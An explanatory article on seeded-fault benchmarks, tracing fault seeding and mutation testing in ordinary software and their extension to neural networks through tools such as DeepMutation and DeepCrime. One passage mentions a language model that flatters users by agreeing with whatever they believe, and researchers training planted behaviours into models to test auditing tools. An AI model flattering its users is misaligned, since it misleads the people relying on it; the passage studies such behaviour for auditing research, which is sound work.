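# Seeded-fault benchmarks for neural networks and what they show about debugging models

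## What a seeded-fault benchmark is, and what counts as a fault in a neural network

A seeded-fault benchmark is a set of programs or models with deliberately planted defects, plus a record of what each defect is and where it is. A person or tool examines the programs or models without seeing the record, and the benchmark's makers score the answers against it. Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since about 2018. They deliberately damage the training code, the training data or the trained network, or train a chosen behaviour into a model, and then measure how well people and tools can find what they did.

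When a debugging tool reports three problems in an ordinary program, nobody can tell whether it missed others, because no complete list of the program's defects exists. Such a list does exist for injected faults, which are defects that somebody put in on purpose, and it serves as the ground truth for scoring the tool. But users of debugging tools mostly care about natural faults, which arise unintentionally in ordinary development, and a tool that finds injected faults may not find natural ones.

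In software testing, a fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is wrong behaviour that somebody can observe when the program runs. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. If a shop gives a discount on orders of 100 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than 100", nothing goes wrong until a customer spends exactly 100. A test is an input together with a check on the output, and the check needs an oracle, a means of telling right output from wrong. The textbook chapter *Testing* explains that an input is usable as test data only if the tester knows what a correct program would do with it. The oracle is trivial for crashes. For a file system, the easiest oracle may be another file system that already works, and for some programs only a person can judge the output.

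### Planting bugs to count the rest

The idea of planting bugs came from radar monitoring. Operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, watched their screens for eight hours at a stretch for events that hardly ever happened, and tests showed that they needed an occasional artificial event to stay alert. The artificial events also gave a measure of how well each operator was doing. Gerald Weinberg borrowed the practice in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) and called it "bebugging". To counter overconfidence among programmers, he proposed a system that would insert random errors into a program and keep a hidden record of their locations. The programmer would then know that the program had errors and that he had not put them there. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and judge programmers, though he noted that the rate at which someone found the planted errors could indicate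 the rate at which he was removing the unknown ones. He also conceded that real bugs are harder to imitate than real aircraft on a radar screen.

Harlan Mills of IBM turned the practice into arithmetic. *Software Quality*, a 1998 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, traces the method to a technical report that Mills wrote in 1972. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others look for as many faults as they can, whatever their origin. If the team finds a certain share of the seeded bugs, Mills's assumption is that it has found the same share of the native ones (the natural faults that were there already). So:

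estimated native bugs = native bugs found ÷ share of seeded bugs found

Suppose a team seeds 100 bugs and finds 80 of them, along with 40 native bugs. If it found the same share of the native bugs, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 of them, and 10 remain. But if native bugs are harder to find and the team caught only 40% of them, there were 100, and 60 remain, six times the estimate. The method works only if seeded and native faults are equally easy to find, and the team can't check this from its counts, which are the same in both cases. Most of the disagreement about seeded-fault benchmarks, for neural networks as much as for ordinary software, is about this assumption.

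The 20 seeded bugs that the team missed are also still in the program. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* counts missed seeded faults in a similar exercise. Testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 original ones, and the answer is that 108 faults remain, 81 original and 27 seeded. The seeded faults are on record, so the team can remove them.

Wildlife specialists had long used the same calculation to count animals. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter by Pezzè and Young, gives the example of a lake with two kinds of fish, chub and trout. A wildlife service tags 1,000 chub and puts them back. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, which puts the number of untagged chub in the lake at about 6,000. The tagged chub can also be used to estimate the number of trout, but only if the two fish are equally easy to catch. In software testing,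 seeded faults correspond to the chub and natural faults to the trout. Testers can't tag natural faults instead, because a tester who has found one cannot forget it and look again.

Two testers working independently can avoid that last problem. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits this variant to M. Hyman. Both people debug the same program, and the bugs that the first one finds serve as the tagged fish. If one person finds *t* bugs, the other finds *s*, and *c* bugs appear on both lists, the program had about *st*/*c* bugs to begin with. This method needs no artificial bugs, but it still assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, which the report doubts. Some bugs seem hard for anyone to find, so both people find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap too much, and the estimate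 covers only the easy bugs. If the two people use different techniques, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. In 1977 nobody had the data to say which effect was larger. The report also offers models that sort bugs by difficulty, but these work only if every bug can be classified correctly.

Small counts also cause error. In the same report's example, a program has 80 native bugs and 20 seeded ones, and a debugger finds 25 bugs in all. If 5 of the 25 are seeded, the estimate is 80 native bugs, which is correct. Finding one more or one fewer seeded bug by chance changes the estimate by at least a fifth, to 63 if 6 are seeded or 105 if 4 are.

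### Mutation testing

Seeding by hand depends on the inventiveness of whoever plants the bugs. Mutation testing, which dates from the same decade, makes them by rule. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a paper that Richard Lipton wrote as a student in 1971, and Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, one of the first dissertations on the subject, credits Lipton with the idea too. Take a three-line program that returns the larger of two numbers:

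```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of injected fault, for example "replace one comparison sign with another". Applying an operator at one place in the program gives a mutant, a copy of the program with that one change. The table shows four mutants and what they return on three tests.

| Version | Change | larger(3, 5) | larger(5, 3) | larger(4, 4) |
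|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Mutant A | `>` becomes `<` | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Mutant B | `return b` becomes `return a` | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mutant C | `a > b` becomes `False` | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mutant D | `>` becomes `>=` | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A test kills a mutant when the mutant's output differs from the original's. A test set that contains only larger(3, 5) kills A and B but not C. It lacks a case where the first number is larger, and adding larger(5, 3) kills C. No test can kill D, because it differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then returning either one gives the same output. Testers call D an equivalent mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent, so the set with one test scores 2/3 and the set with two scores 3/3.

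No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person has to check for them. Counting them also lowers the score. In an example from *Fault-Based Testing*, seven tests kill one of four mutants, for a score of 25%, which rises to 33% when one equivalent mutant is excluded. Other mutants are too easy to kill. Any test will kill a mutant that goes wrong on every input, so that mutant cannot separate a good test set from a poor one. The chapter therefore counts a mutant as useful only if it behaves differently from the original on at most a small fraction of the tests.

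Mutation testing has another limitation that matters a good deal for neural networks. It compares the mutant with the original program, and the original may be wrong. The example program in *Fault-Based Testing* converts line endings between computer systems. One of its mutants survived a test that should have killed it, a file that mixed DOS and Unix line endings, because the original program failed on that file in exactly the same way. One of the textbook's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

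Mutation operators make tiny changes, but many natural faults are larger. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed two ideas to connect the two. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write programs that are close to correct ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) stated this more formally, as the assumption that either the program computes the function its author intended or some program in a set of near neighbours does. The second, the coupling effect, is that test data sensitive enough to expose all the simple errors in a program will also expose more complex ones. The usual argument for it is that a complex fault amounts to several simple changes at once, so a test that catches one of those changes by itself should catch the whole fault, unless the other changes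 hide its effect.

Budd and colleagues treated the coupling effect as an open question and answered it for some small classes of program. One class was decision tables, which are lists of rules that say which actions to take under which conditions. If every rule leads to a different set of actions, tests that kill all the simple mutants also distinguish the table from all of its more distant neighbours. This fails once two rules may share the same actions. Budd and colleagues gave a pair of tables that do different things, even though a test set that kills every mutant of the first table gives the same results for both. The coupling effect therefore does not always hold, and finding out whether it holds often enough in practice takes experiments, many of which have been done on ordinary software.

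The competent programmer hypothesis has drawn criticism as well. Shape of Code's *mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) accepts that programs may well be close to correct, but questions whether it follows that small mechanical changes resemble the mistakes programmers make. This objection seems right, since few people would accidentally write a mutant like C above, with a condition fixed at `False`. It matters less for grading tests, though. If the coupling effect holds, a mutant does not have to look like a natural fault, as long as the same tests catch both.

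### What changes with a neural network

Developers write the logic of an ordinary program as code, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its structure and its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. During training, an algorithm goes through many examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors. *DeepMutation* (2018), an early attempt to bring mutation testing to such systems, starts from this difference between programs and networks. Because of it, a fault can lie outside the code. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) that even when the code that builds a network contains no bug, the network may behave incorrectly because somebody chose the wrong training settings or used data that did not represent the task.

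This makes several terms from mutation testing harder to apply. The starting weights, and usually the order of the examples, are chosen at random, so two runs of the same training code produce networks that give different outputs for some inputs. A mutant and the original may differ on one photograph just by chance, so deciding whether a mutant has been killed becomes a statistical judgement. "Close to correct" is also less meaningful for training code. A one-word change to an ordinary program often has a local effect, but changing the word that names the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, can alter every weight in the network.

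The oracle is the hardest thing to replace. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a picture of a cat, which is why people train networks for such jobs. Developers have a test set of examples with known answers and the network's overall accuracy on it, say 95%. A network with that accuracy gets one example in twenty wrong, but no single error shows that anybody made a mistake, because a sound training run would have produced some errors too.

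In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) say that a deep-learning component (one built by training a network with many layers) has a fault when the component as a whole is "functionally insufficient" for its task and the root cause is a human error in developing or training it. They take the quoted phrase from the standard ISO/PAS 21448:2019. They exclude bugs in the software libraries that developers use to build networks. *TopoMap* (2025) uses much the same definition and credits it to Humbatova and colleagues.

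Under this definition, a fault requires both a human error and insufficient performance. A network that reads number plates badly because the photographs are too blurred for anyone to read has no fault, since nobody made a mistake. Nor is there a fault if someone mistypes a training setting but the network learns just as well anyway. The definition describes reasonably well the things developers complain about, such as a badly chosen loss function or a training set with far too few examples of one class.

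A learned shortcut fits the definition of a fault less easily. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data and that the network uses in place of the thing people care about. For example, a network trained to spot pneumonia in X-rays may learn to detect a hospital's corner stamp if most of the sick patients came from that hospital. It will score well on test images from the same hospitals, so by the usual measure it is sufficient. It becomes insufficient only when someone restates the task to include other hospitals. The choice of data can be seen as the human error, and Humbatova and colleagues do count an unrepresentative training set as a source of faults. That reading is fair, but it finds the error in hindsight, since the developers may have used all the data there was.

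Unwanted behaviour in a language model, a network trained to produce text, is even harder to fit into the definition. A model that agrees with whatever its user believes may be adequate for nearly every task, some users will prefer it, and its training may have run exactly as planned. Whether the flattery is a fault depends on what the developers wanted, which they may never have written down. Benchmarks for language models therefore need a looser definition, roughly a behaviour that the developers did not intend or do not know about. Researchers can imitate such a case by deliberately training a behaviour into a model (a planted behaviour). The ground truth is then a description of how the model acts. There may be no faulty line of code for a tool to find, and someone has to decide whether the tool's description means the same thing as the researchers'.

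### Grading tests, grading tools and estimating what remains

People seed faults for three purposes, each with different requirements for the faults. Grading tests is the least demanding. The tester wants to know whether a test set is thorough, so a mutant can look odd as long as the tests that kill it also catch natural faults. *DeepMutation* states that its mutation operators exist to evaluate test data "instead of directly simulating the human faults".

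To grade a debugging tool, a benchmark gives it a model already known to be faulty, and the tool has to identify the part responsible, which researchers call fault localisation, or repair it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) presents a benchmark of 25 injected faults of nine types, spread over six models. Its comparison of localisation tools covers only some of those models, because one of the tools, DeepDiagnosis, did not work on the others. Resemblance to natural faults matters much more when grading debugging tools, because a tool that checks for a list of familiar mistakes will score very well if the benchmark's operators make exactly those mistakes, but it may be of little help to a developer who has made a different one. Humbatova and colleagues proposed their catalogue of faults as a source for seeding partly because injected faults ought to resemble real ones.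 The 2025 benchmark's small size is also a problem. Even when all 25 faults are used, each is worth four percentage points, so a small gap between two tools can come from a single fault.

Estimating how many natural faults remain, as Mills intended, requires the strongest assumption, that injected and natural faults are equally easy to find. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the necessary assumptions troubling, but adds that a prediction with known weaknesses is better than a guess. Mutation scores can be misused in the same way. Killing 80% of the mutants implies catching 80% of the natural faults only if the mutants are a fair statistical sample of the faults that occur, which the chapter considers implausible. With neural networks, it is also unclear how to count faults, since an unrepresentative training set could be one fault or ten. If an auditing tool, which searches a model for behaviours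 its developers did not intend, finds nine out of ten planted behaviours, that does not show that it has missed only a tenth of the natural ones.

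## How well artificial bugs have stood in for real ones in ordinary software

Developers of ordinary software keep past versions of their code, which lets researchers check whether injected faults are good substitutes for natural ones. Undoing a bug fix puts the natural fault back into the program, and the fix shows where the fault is. Researchers can then run the same tests and debugging tools on both kinds of fault and compare the results.

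### Collections of natural faults

For years researchers had few natural faults to work with. The popular Siemens suite consists of seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, and people planted all of its faults by hand. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, counted about 1,400 papers that had used these programs. The larger Software-artifact Infrastructure Repository (SIR) has 81 programs, but only 36 come with natural faults, and those 36 have a median length of 120 lines.

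Much of the early evidence came from a single C program called space, which has 5,905 lines and 38 known natural faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to natural faults, whereas faults planted by hand seem to be harder to detect than natural ones. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program and faults with a different mutation tool, and found only a weak link between detecting mutants and detecting natural faults.

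Just and colleagues assembled a much larger set, Defects4J. They searched the histories of five Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and found 1,179 candidates. Of these, 836 compiled, and in 437 of those at least one test failed because of the fault and passed after the fix. Developers often mix a fix with other changes, so the researchers separated the two by hand and dropped the cases where they could not, which left 357 faults. The collection therefore contains only faults that somebody noticed, fixed and could demonstrate with an automatic test. Version 2.0 has 835 faults from 17 Java systems, according to *Back to the Future!* (2023).

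### Using mutants to grade tests

When developers find a bug, they usually add a test that exposes it or strengthen an existing test. Just and colleagues used this practice to measure coupling. For each fault, they built pairs of test sets that differed only in the test that exposed the fault. If this test also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants. They made the mutants by replacing constants or operators such as `+`, altering conditions, or deleting statements.

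By this measure, 73% of the natural faults were coupled to mutants. Part of this coupling is due to coverage, the amount of code the tests run. A test that reaches new code kills many mutants just by running it, and in this experiment such tests killed 28 extra mutants on average. But 258 of the 480 fault-exposing tests added no coverage. Of these, 59% killed at least one extra mutant, and the average was only two. For a typical fault, the coupling therefore depends on very few mutants.

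For the other 95 faults, no fault-exposing test killed an extra mutant. Just and colleagues concluded that stronger or additional mutation operators would have covered 32 of them, such as calls with two arguments in the wrong order. They could not think of a suitable operator for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Another seven needed code removed. In one of the subtler faults, a program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero, but in computer arithmetic the product of two non-zero numbers can also come out as zero.

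In a second experiment, the researchers used test-generation programs to produce 35,141 test sets and compared those that caught a fault with those that missed it. For 182 of the 194 faults where this comparison was possible, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the scores counted only mutants in code that both sets ran.

Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults with Defects4J 2.0*, reached much the same conclusion on the larger collection. Coupling mostly holds, but capturing all the faults would take additional operators. Results also depend on the mutation tool. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* reports that IBIR revealed about 90% of the Defects4J faults considered, against about 74% for μBERT and 73% for PIT. But IBIR makes about twice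 as many mutants as PIT and more than six times as many as μBERT, which may explain some of its lead.

### Controlling for the number of tests

A large test set kills more mutants and catches more natural faults than a small one because it contains more tests. This alone would produce a correlation between mutants killed and natural faults caught, even if mutants had nothing to do with natural faults. Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests.

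Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, controlled for test set size. They used 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 from CoREBench, a collection of natural faults in C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 test sets of random sizes from the pool. Most of the correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they drew test sets of equal size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. The results were similar for the Java and C programs.

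To find the reason, Papadakis and colleagues also compared the tests that exposed each real fault with the tests that killed each mutant. For half of the faults, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or more on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. A mutation score counts every mutant equally, so the few that behave like the real fault have little influence on it.

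Killing mutants can still be useful despite these weak correlations. Papadakis and colleagues took the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores and compared them with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring sets were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Defects4J and 46 in CoREBench. The improvement was not significant for 93 of the 231 Defects4J faults and 9 of the 68 CoREBench faults. A tester who aims for a very high mutation score will therefore probably end up with better tests, but researchers learn much less from comparing two test sets with middling scores, especially if one set is larger.

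Holding test-set size fixed is a fairly strict control. Testers usually raise a mutation score by adding tests, so the control removes some of the improvement they wanted. But that doesn't make the score a good way to compare test sets, because counting the tests might give much of the same information.

### Faults that look real

Because mutants often don't look like programmers' mistakes, several newer tools imitate past bugs instead. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) tested whether artificial faults that look like real ones in the code also behave like them.

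They compared four tools on Defects4J 2.0. PiTest (the PIT mentioned above) makes simple changes by rule. IBIR takes common patterns of bug fixes and applies them in reverse. μBERT uses a language model trained on code. The fourth, DeepMutation, is a neural network trained on about 787,000 past bug fixes, and is unrelated to the method of the same name for testing neural networks. To measure how alike two pieces of code looked, the researchers used BLEU, a score from machine translation based on the short sequences of words that two texts share. To measure how alike they behaved, they compared which tests failed:

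similarity = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the first × tests that fail on the second)

Suppose two tests expose a natural fault, and a mutant fails those two tests and one more. Their similarity is 2 ÷ √(2 × 3), or about 0.82. Ojdanic and colleagues counted a mutant as resembling a natural fault only if the similarity was 1, which requires both to fail exactly the same tests.

By this standard, IBIR produced a match for 76% of the natural faults, PiTest for 65%, μBERT for 61% and DeepMutation for 10%. Similarity in the code did not reflect similarity in behaviour. In one of the study's examples, a programmer forgets to check that an object exists before using it. PiTest replaces the check's condition with `true`, so the program always goes ahead. The two faulty programs do exactly the same thing, although few programmers would type PiTest's version and its BLEU score against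 the natural fault is only 0.48.

Knowledge of past bugs does help in making mutants. IBIR, which got its patterns from real bug fixes, kept a lead of about 10% when the researchers compared equal numbers of mutants. DeepMutation's figure was low partly because it made far fewer mutants than the others, though its mutants were also easier to kill. The study undermines the use of textual similarity to judge whether injected faults are realistic enough for grading tests. The measure of behaviour is also limited, since two programs that fail the same tests may still differ on inputs that no test covers.

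### Using mutants to rank debugging tools

All of these studies are about tests. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, asked whether injected faults also show which debugging tools are best. They compared seven fault localisation techniques, each of which takes a program with at least one failing test and ranks the program's statements from most to least suspicious.

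Five of the techniques look only at which tests run which statements. A statement is suspicious if failing tests often run it and passing tests seldom do. One of the five, Ochiai, uses this formula:

suspicion = failing tests that run the statement ÷ √(all failing tests × all tests that run the statement)

If both of a program's failing tests and two of its passing tests run a statement, that statement's suspicion score is 2 ÷ √(2 × 4), or about 0.71. If 14 passing tests run it instead of two, the score drops to about 0.35. The other four techniques (DStar, Barinel, Tarantula and Op2) use different formulas on the same counts.

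The remaining two techniques, Metallaxis and MUSE, use mutants to find the fault. They alter each statement of the faulty program in various ways and record how the test results change. If altering a statement makes failing tests pass, the fault is probably in that statement.

Pearson and colleagues ran all seven on 310 natural faults from Defects4J and on 2,995 mutants. To make the comparison fair, they put each mutant in a statement that the developers had changed to fix a natural fault, and used the same developer-written tests for both. The table gives each technique's average EXAM score, which is the position of the faulty statement in the list divided by the number of statements in the program, so lower is better. A score of 0.04 means that in a program of 1,000 statements, the faulty one is 40th on the list.

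| Technique | Score on injected faults | Place | Score on natural faults | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 1 | 0.0753 | 6 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 2 | 0.0476 | 5 |
| DStar | 0.0510 | 3 | 0.0404 | 1 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 4 | 0.0405 | 2 |
| Barinel | 0.0562 | 5 | 0.0416 | 3 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 6 | 0.0429 | 4 |
| MUSE | 0.0781 | 7 | 0.2061 | 7 |

Metallaxis drops from first place on injected faults to sixth on natural ones. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten earlier claims that one technique beats another, most of them based on injected faults. Seven held up on the injected faults in their study, but none did on the natural faults. There, six of the differences were statistically insignificant, and in the other four the supposedly worse technique did better. A longer version of the study, *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), used slightly more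 faults of both kinds and reached the same conclusion.

Only two of the four reversed claims, that Metallaxis beats Ochiai and that Op2 beats Ochiai, were right for injected faults and reversed for natural ones. Both differences were small. The other two claims, that MUSE beats Op2 and that MUSE beats Tarantula, had already failed on the injected faults. DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula finish in the same order on both sets, though the gaps between them on natural faults are too small to matter. The injected faults seem to have misled researchers by making tiny differences between formulas look important and mutation-based techniques look better than they were.

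Neither sample size nor fault length explains this. When Pearson and colleagues averaged the results for the mutants of each natural fault, leaving 310 results on each side, the differences on injected faults were still significant. The rankings were also still unrelated when they looked only at natural faults confined to a single line.

How well Metallaxis performs relative to the other techniques depends on the measure. When Pearson and colleagues ranked the seven techniques separately on each natural fault and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first. It usually does slightly better than the others, but it occasionally fails so badly that its average score is much worse. Someone who wants the faulty line near the top of the list most of the time might still prefer it.

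### Why the same faults can suit one purpose and not the other

The mutation-based techniques had an advantage on mutants that they do not have on natural faults, because they can find a mutant by undoing it. If a mutation operator has changed `a + b` to `a - b`, a technique that tries out mutations will eventually change it back, and every failing test will pass. Almost no natural fault can be undone by a single mutation. About 10% of the natural faults involve statements that the mutation tool cannot change, so the techniques rank those statements last.

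None of this matters much when mutants are used to grade tests, because a test only checks what the program does. A debugging tool has to find the fault in the code, so the fault's size, its position and the kind of change that made it can all affect the result. Ranking several tools places a stricter requirement on the benchmark, which must be equally fair to all of them. A benchmark that is somewhat too easy for every tool may still rank them correctly.

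The right answer is also harder to define for natural faults. A mutant has one faulty statement, but Pearson and colleagues report that 76% of real bug fixes span several statements and that 30% consist of adding new code. When a fix only adds code, the faulty program may contain no wrong statement for a tool to identify. One Defects4J fault was a missing `if` in a series of similar checks, and the developer could have put it in any of three places. Pearson and colleagues had to work out by hand which places to accept. They also scored faults with several statements in three ways, requiring a tool to find one, half or all of the faulty statements. The comparison between techniques gave similar results each way.

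Tools that look for bugs without running the program have shown a similar gap. Pearson and colleagues cite a study by Cifuentes and colleagues in which five such tools averaged 46% accuracy on synthetic bugs and 20% on real ones.

Security testing offers a more extreme case. LAVA (2016) automatically adds memory errors to C programs, each triggered only when part of the input has a particular value. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers, which search for crashes by trying huge numbers of inputs, on 20 programs with injected bugs, including a set made with LAVA. The programs also contained 50 known natural bugs. The fuzzers found many of the injected bugs and none of the natural ones. One likely reason is that the injected bugs were much closer to code that fuzzers reach easily. Applied to these results, Mills's method would have estimated that no natural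 bugs were left.

### When tools become fitted to one collection

Results like these are a good reason to test debugging tools on natural faults, and Defects4J is one of the most widely used collections of them. But if researchers keep adjusting their techniques to score higher on the same few hundred faults, some of the improvement will come from peculiarities of those faults. In the original Defects4J, 239 of the 357 faults (67%) came from two programs, a compiler and a mathematics library, so a technique that suits those two will score well overall even if it does poorly on other software.

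Pearson and colleagues' study also runs this risk. After seeing where the existing techniques went wrong, they designed new ones that combine mutants with coverage, and tested them on 395 natural faults from Defects4J, including the ones they had just studied. The best new technique ranked a faulty statement in the top five for 36% of the faults, compared with 30% for DStar and 29% for Metallaxis. The improvement may well be real, but results on a fresh set of faults would be better evidence, and they themselves call for checks on other programs and tests.

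Defects4J may also make fault localisation look easier than it is. Just and colleagues explain that developers typically write the test that exposes a fault after they have discovered the fault. A tool that receives this test therefore benefits from knowledge that a developer facing a new failure would not have. The fixes are also public, so the training data of a tool that learns from published code may include some of them.

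Using several collections of bugs reduces the risk of fitting tools to one of them. *Back to the Future!* lists others, including ManyBugs, QuixBugs, Bugs.jar and BugSwarm. The choice of collection can matter a lot. Papadakis and colleagues used both Defects4J and CoREBench, and found that the benefit of a high mutation score was about four times as large in one as in the other.

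## Injecting faults into training code, training data or finished weights

Injecting a fault into an ordinary program means editing its code. For a neural network, it can mean editing the training data, the training program or the finished weights. Editing the data or the program is called before-training injection, and it has no effect until the network is retrained. Editing the weights or layers of a finished network is called after-training injection, and it takes effect at once.

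### A digit classifier with faults in three places

Researchers have tried most of the tools for this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A small network can learn to name the digits with about 99% accuracy. A simplified training program, written with the Keras library, might look like this:

```
model = Sequential([
    Conv2D(32, 3, activation="relu"),
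    MaxPooling2D(2),
    Flatten(),
    Dense(10, activation="softmax")])
model.compile(loss="categorical_crossentropy", optimizer="adam")
model.fit(images, labels, epochs=12)
```

The first lines stack the layers, the last of which gives each of the ten digits a score. An activation function such as `relu` transforms a layer's output, and without such functions extra layers would add very little. The `compile` line sets the loss function and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. The optimiser's learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. The `fit` line trains the network for 12 epochs, or passes through the data.

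| Where | Change | Retrain? | Mistake it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Label some 7s as 1s | Yes | Mislabelling |
| Data | Delete some images | Yes | Collecting too few, or deleting some by accident |
| Data | Duplicate some images | Yes | Collecting the same image from two sources |
| Program | Replace the loss function | Yes | Choosing the wrong one |
| Program | Remove an activation function | Yes | Forgetting it |
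| Program | Lower the learning rate | Yes | Choosing a poor setting |
| Program | Cut 12 epochs to 1 | Yes | Stopping too early |
| Program | Delete a layer | Yes | Losing a line of code |
| Weights | Add noise to some weights | No | None known |
| Weights | Block a neuron | No | None known |
| Weights | Remove a layer | No | None known |

A neuron in the finished network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Adding noise might change a weight of 0.50 to 0.55 or 0.43. Blocking a neuron means setting the weights on its outgoing connections to zero, so that later layers receive nothing from it. A layer can be removed only if its input and output have the same shape, because otherwise its neighbours no longer fit together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) found in *MuFF* that only the dropout layers in their digit network met this condition. Dropout switches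 off random neurons during training and does nothing afterwards, so removing these layers did not change the predictions.

### The first tools

Two teams published mutation tools for neural networks in 2018. MuNN has five operators, all for finished networks, such as deleting neurons or changing weight values. *DeepMutation* has eight operators for the training data and training program and another eight for the finished network. The second group is mainly meant to save the time of retraining for each mutant, much as some tools for ordinary software mutate the compiled program to avoid compiling each mutant.

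Its designers did not simply run an ordinary mutation tool on the training program. They argued that even a slight change to such a program often makes it crash, or makes training go so badly that anyone would notice. They therefore designed their own program operators to avoid drastic effects. The layer-deletion operator, for instance, deletes only layers whose removal makes little difference.

To check whether the mutants could be used to distinguish good test data from bad, they altered 1% of the training data, weights or neurons and compared two kinds of test set. One contained images sampled evenly from all ten classes, and the other took about 80% of its images from a single class. The even sets scored higher in every comparison. This was a fairly easy check, since counting the images in each class would have revealed the same difference. In some cases, the after-training mutants also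 separated the sets much less clearly. For the smallest network, before-training mutants misread an average of 2.43% of an even set of 5,000 images and 0.13% of an uneven one, while after-training mutants misread 4.55% and 4.30%.

The same team's next tool, DeepMutation++ (2019), kept only the after-training operators. It added nine for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

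### Operators drawn from reported faults

Neither team had started from a record of the mistakes developers make. Humbatova and colleagues compiled one, a taxonomy of 92 types of fault in five groups: model structure, the shape and format of inputs, training, GPU use, and the use of library functions. They read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, only 149 of which concerned faults specific to deep learning, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Of the 15 broader categories, 13 had each been encountered by at least half of the 21 other developers they surveyed.

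Interviewees described faults that were mostly absent from the online material. Too little training data came up 14 times in interviews and never online, and too many or too few layers came up 15 times in interviews and once online. Asking online doesn't usually solve such problems, which may be why people rarely post about them.

Humbatova and colleagues then compared the taxonomy with the existing mutation operators. Seven of DeepMutation's eight before-training operators matched a fault developers had reported. The exception was shuffling the training data. But the seven covered only 6 of the 92 fault types in the taxonomy, and the after-training operators matched none.

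Three members of the team built a tool to narrow this gap, described in *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021). Two of them went through the material behind the taxonomy and discarded faults that always crash the program, because any test would catch those. For each remaining fault, they wrote a short description and proposed an operator to imitate it. They initially agreed on 42 of 49 labels from the interviews and settled the other seven in a meeting. In most of those seven, one of them thought that no operator could imitate the fault. The taxonomy yielded 27 operators. Two other studies of deep-learning bugs, by Islam and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, added five and three more, for a total of 35.

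DeepCrime implements 24 of the 35 operators. Ten of the 11 it leaves out alter layers, for example by adding or removing one or changing its number of neurons. Such a change often forces further changes in neighbouring layers and may crash the program. DeepCrime therefore can't make the missing-layer fault in the table above, or imitate a network with too many or too few layers, which was one of the most common complaints in the interviews. None of the 35 operators directly imitates missing preprocessing (forgetting to scale the pixel values, for example), which was the most frequently reported fault in the taxonomy, with 33 mentions.

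These omissions matter if the operators are meant to represent real faults. Later studies, including Jahangirova and colleagues and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), still use the taxonomy to classify faults. The 2025 study selected faults from the defect4ML collection and counted 25 separate defects in them. Seven were poor training settings and five were wrong activation functions, both of which DeepCrime can at least partly imitate. But another three were missing preprocessing, and five concerned the type of model or its layers.

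### Two operators at work

DeepCrime's operator for wrong labels has two parameters, a label and a percentage. If the label is 7 and the percentage is 20, the tool gives 20% of the images of sevens a different label, chosen at random. If the user doesn't name a label, the tool uses the most common one in the training set.

The user can also leave the percentage open, and DeepCrime will search for a small one that still has an effect. It starts at 100% and halves the percentage as long as a statistical test detects a change in accuracy. If 50% has no effect, it tries 75%. It stops when the remaining range is narrow enough. For the digit classifier, the search found an effect over 97% of the range, so mislabelling about 3% of the images of one digit was enough to change accuracy detectably.

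The operator that changes an activation function takes a layer and a new function as parameters, so in the program above it might replace `relu` in the first layer with `tanh`. Activation functions have no natural order from mild to severe, so DeepCrime tries every function on its list instead of halving a range. When Humbatova and colleagues did this for the digit classifier, 56% of the replacements had a detectable effect.

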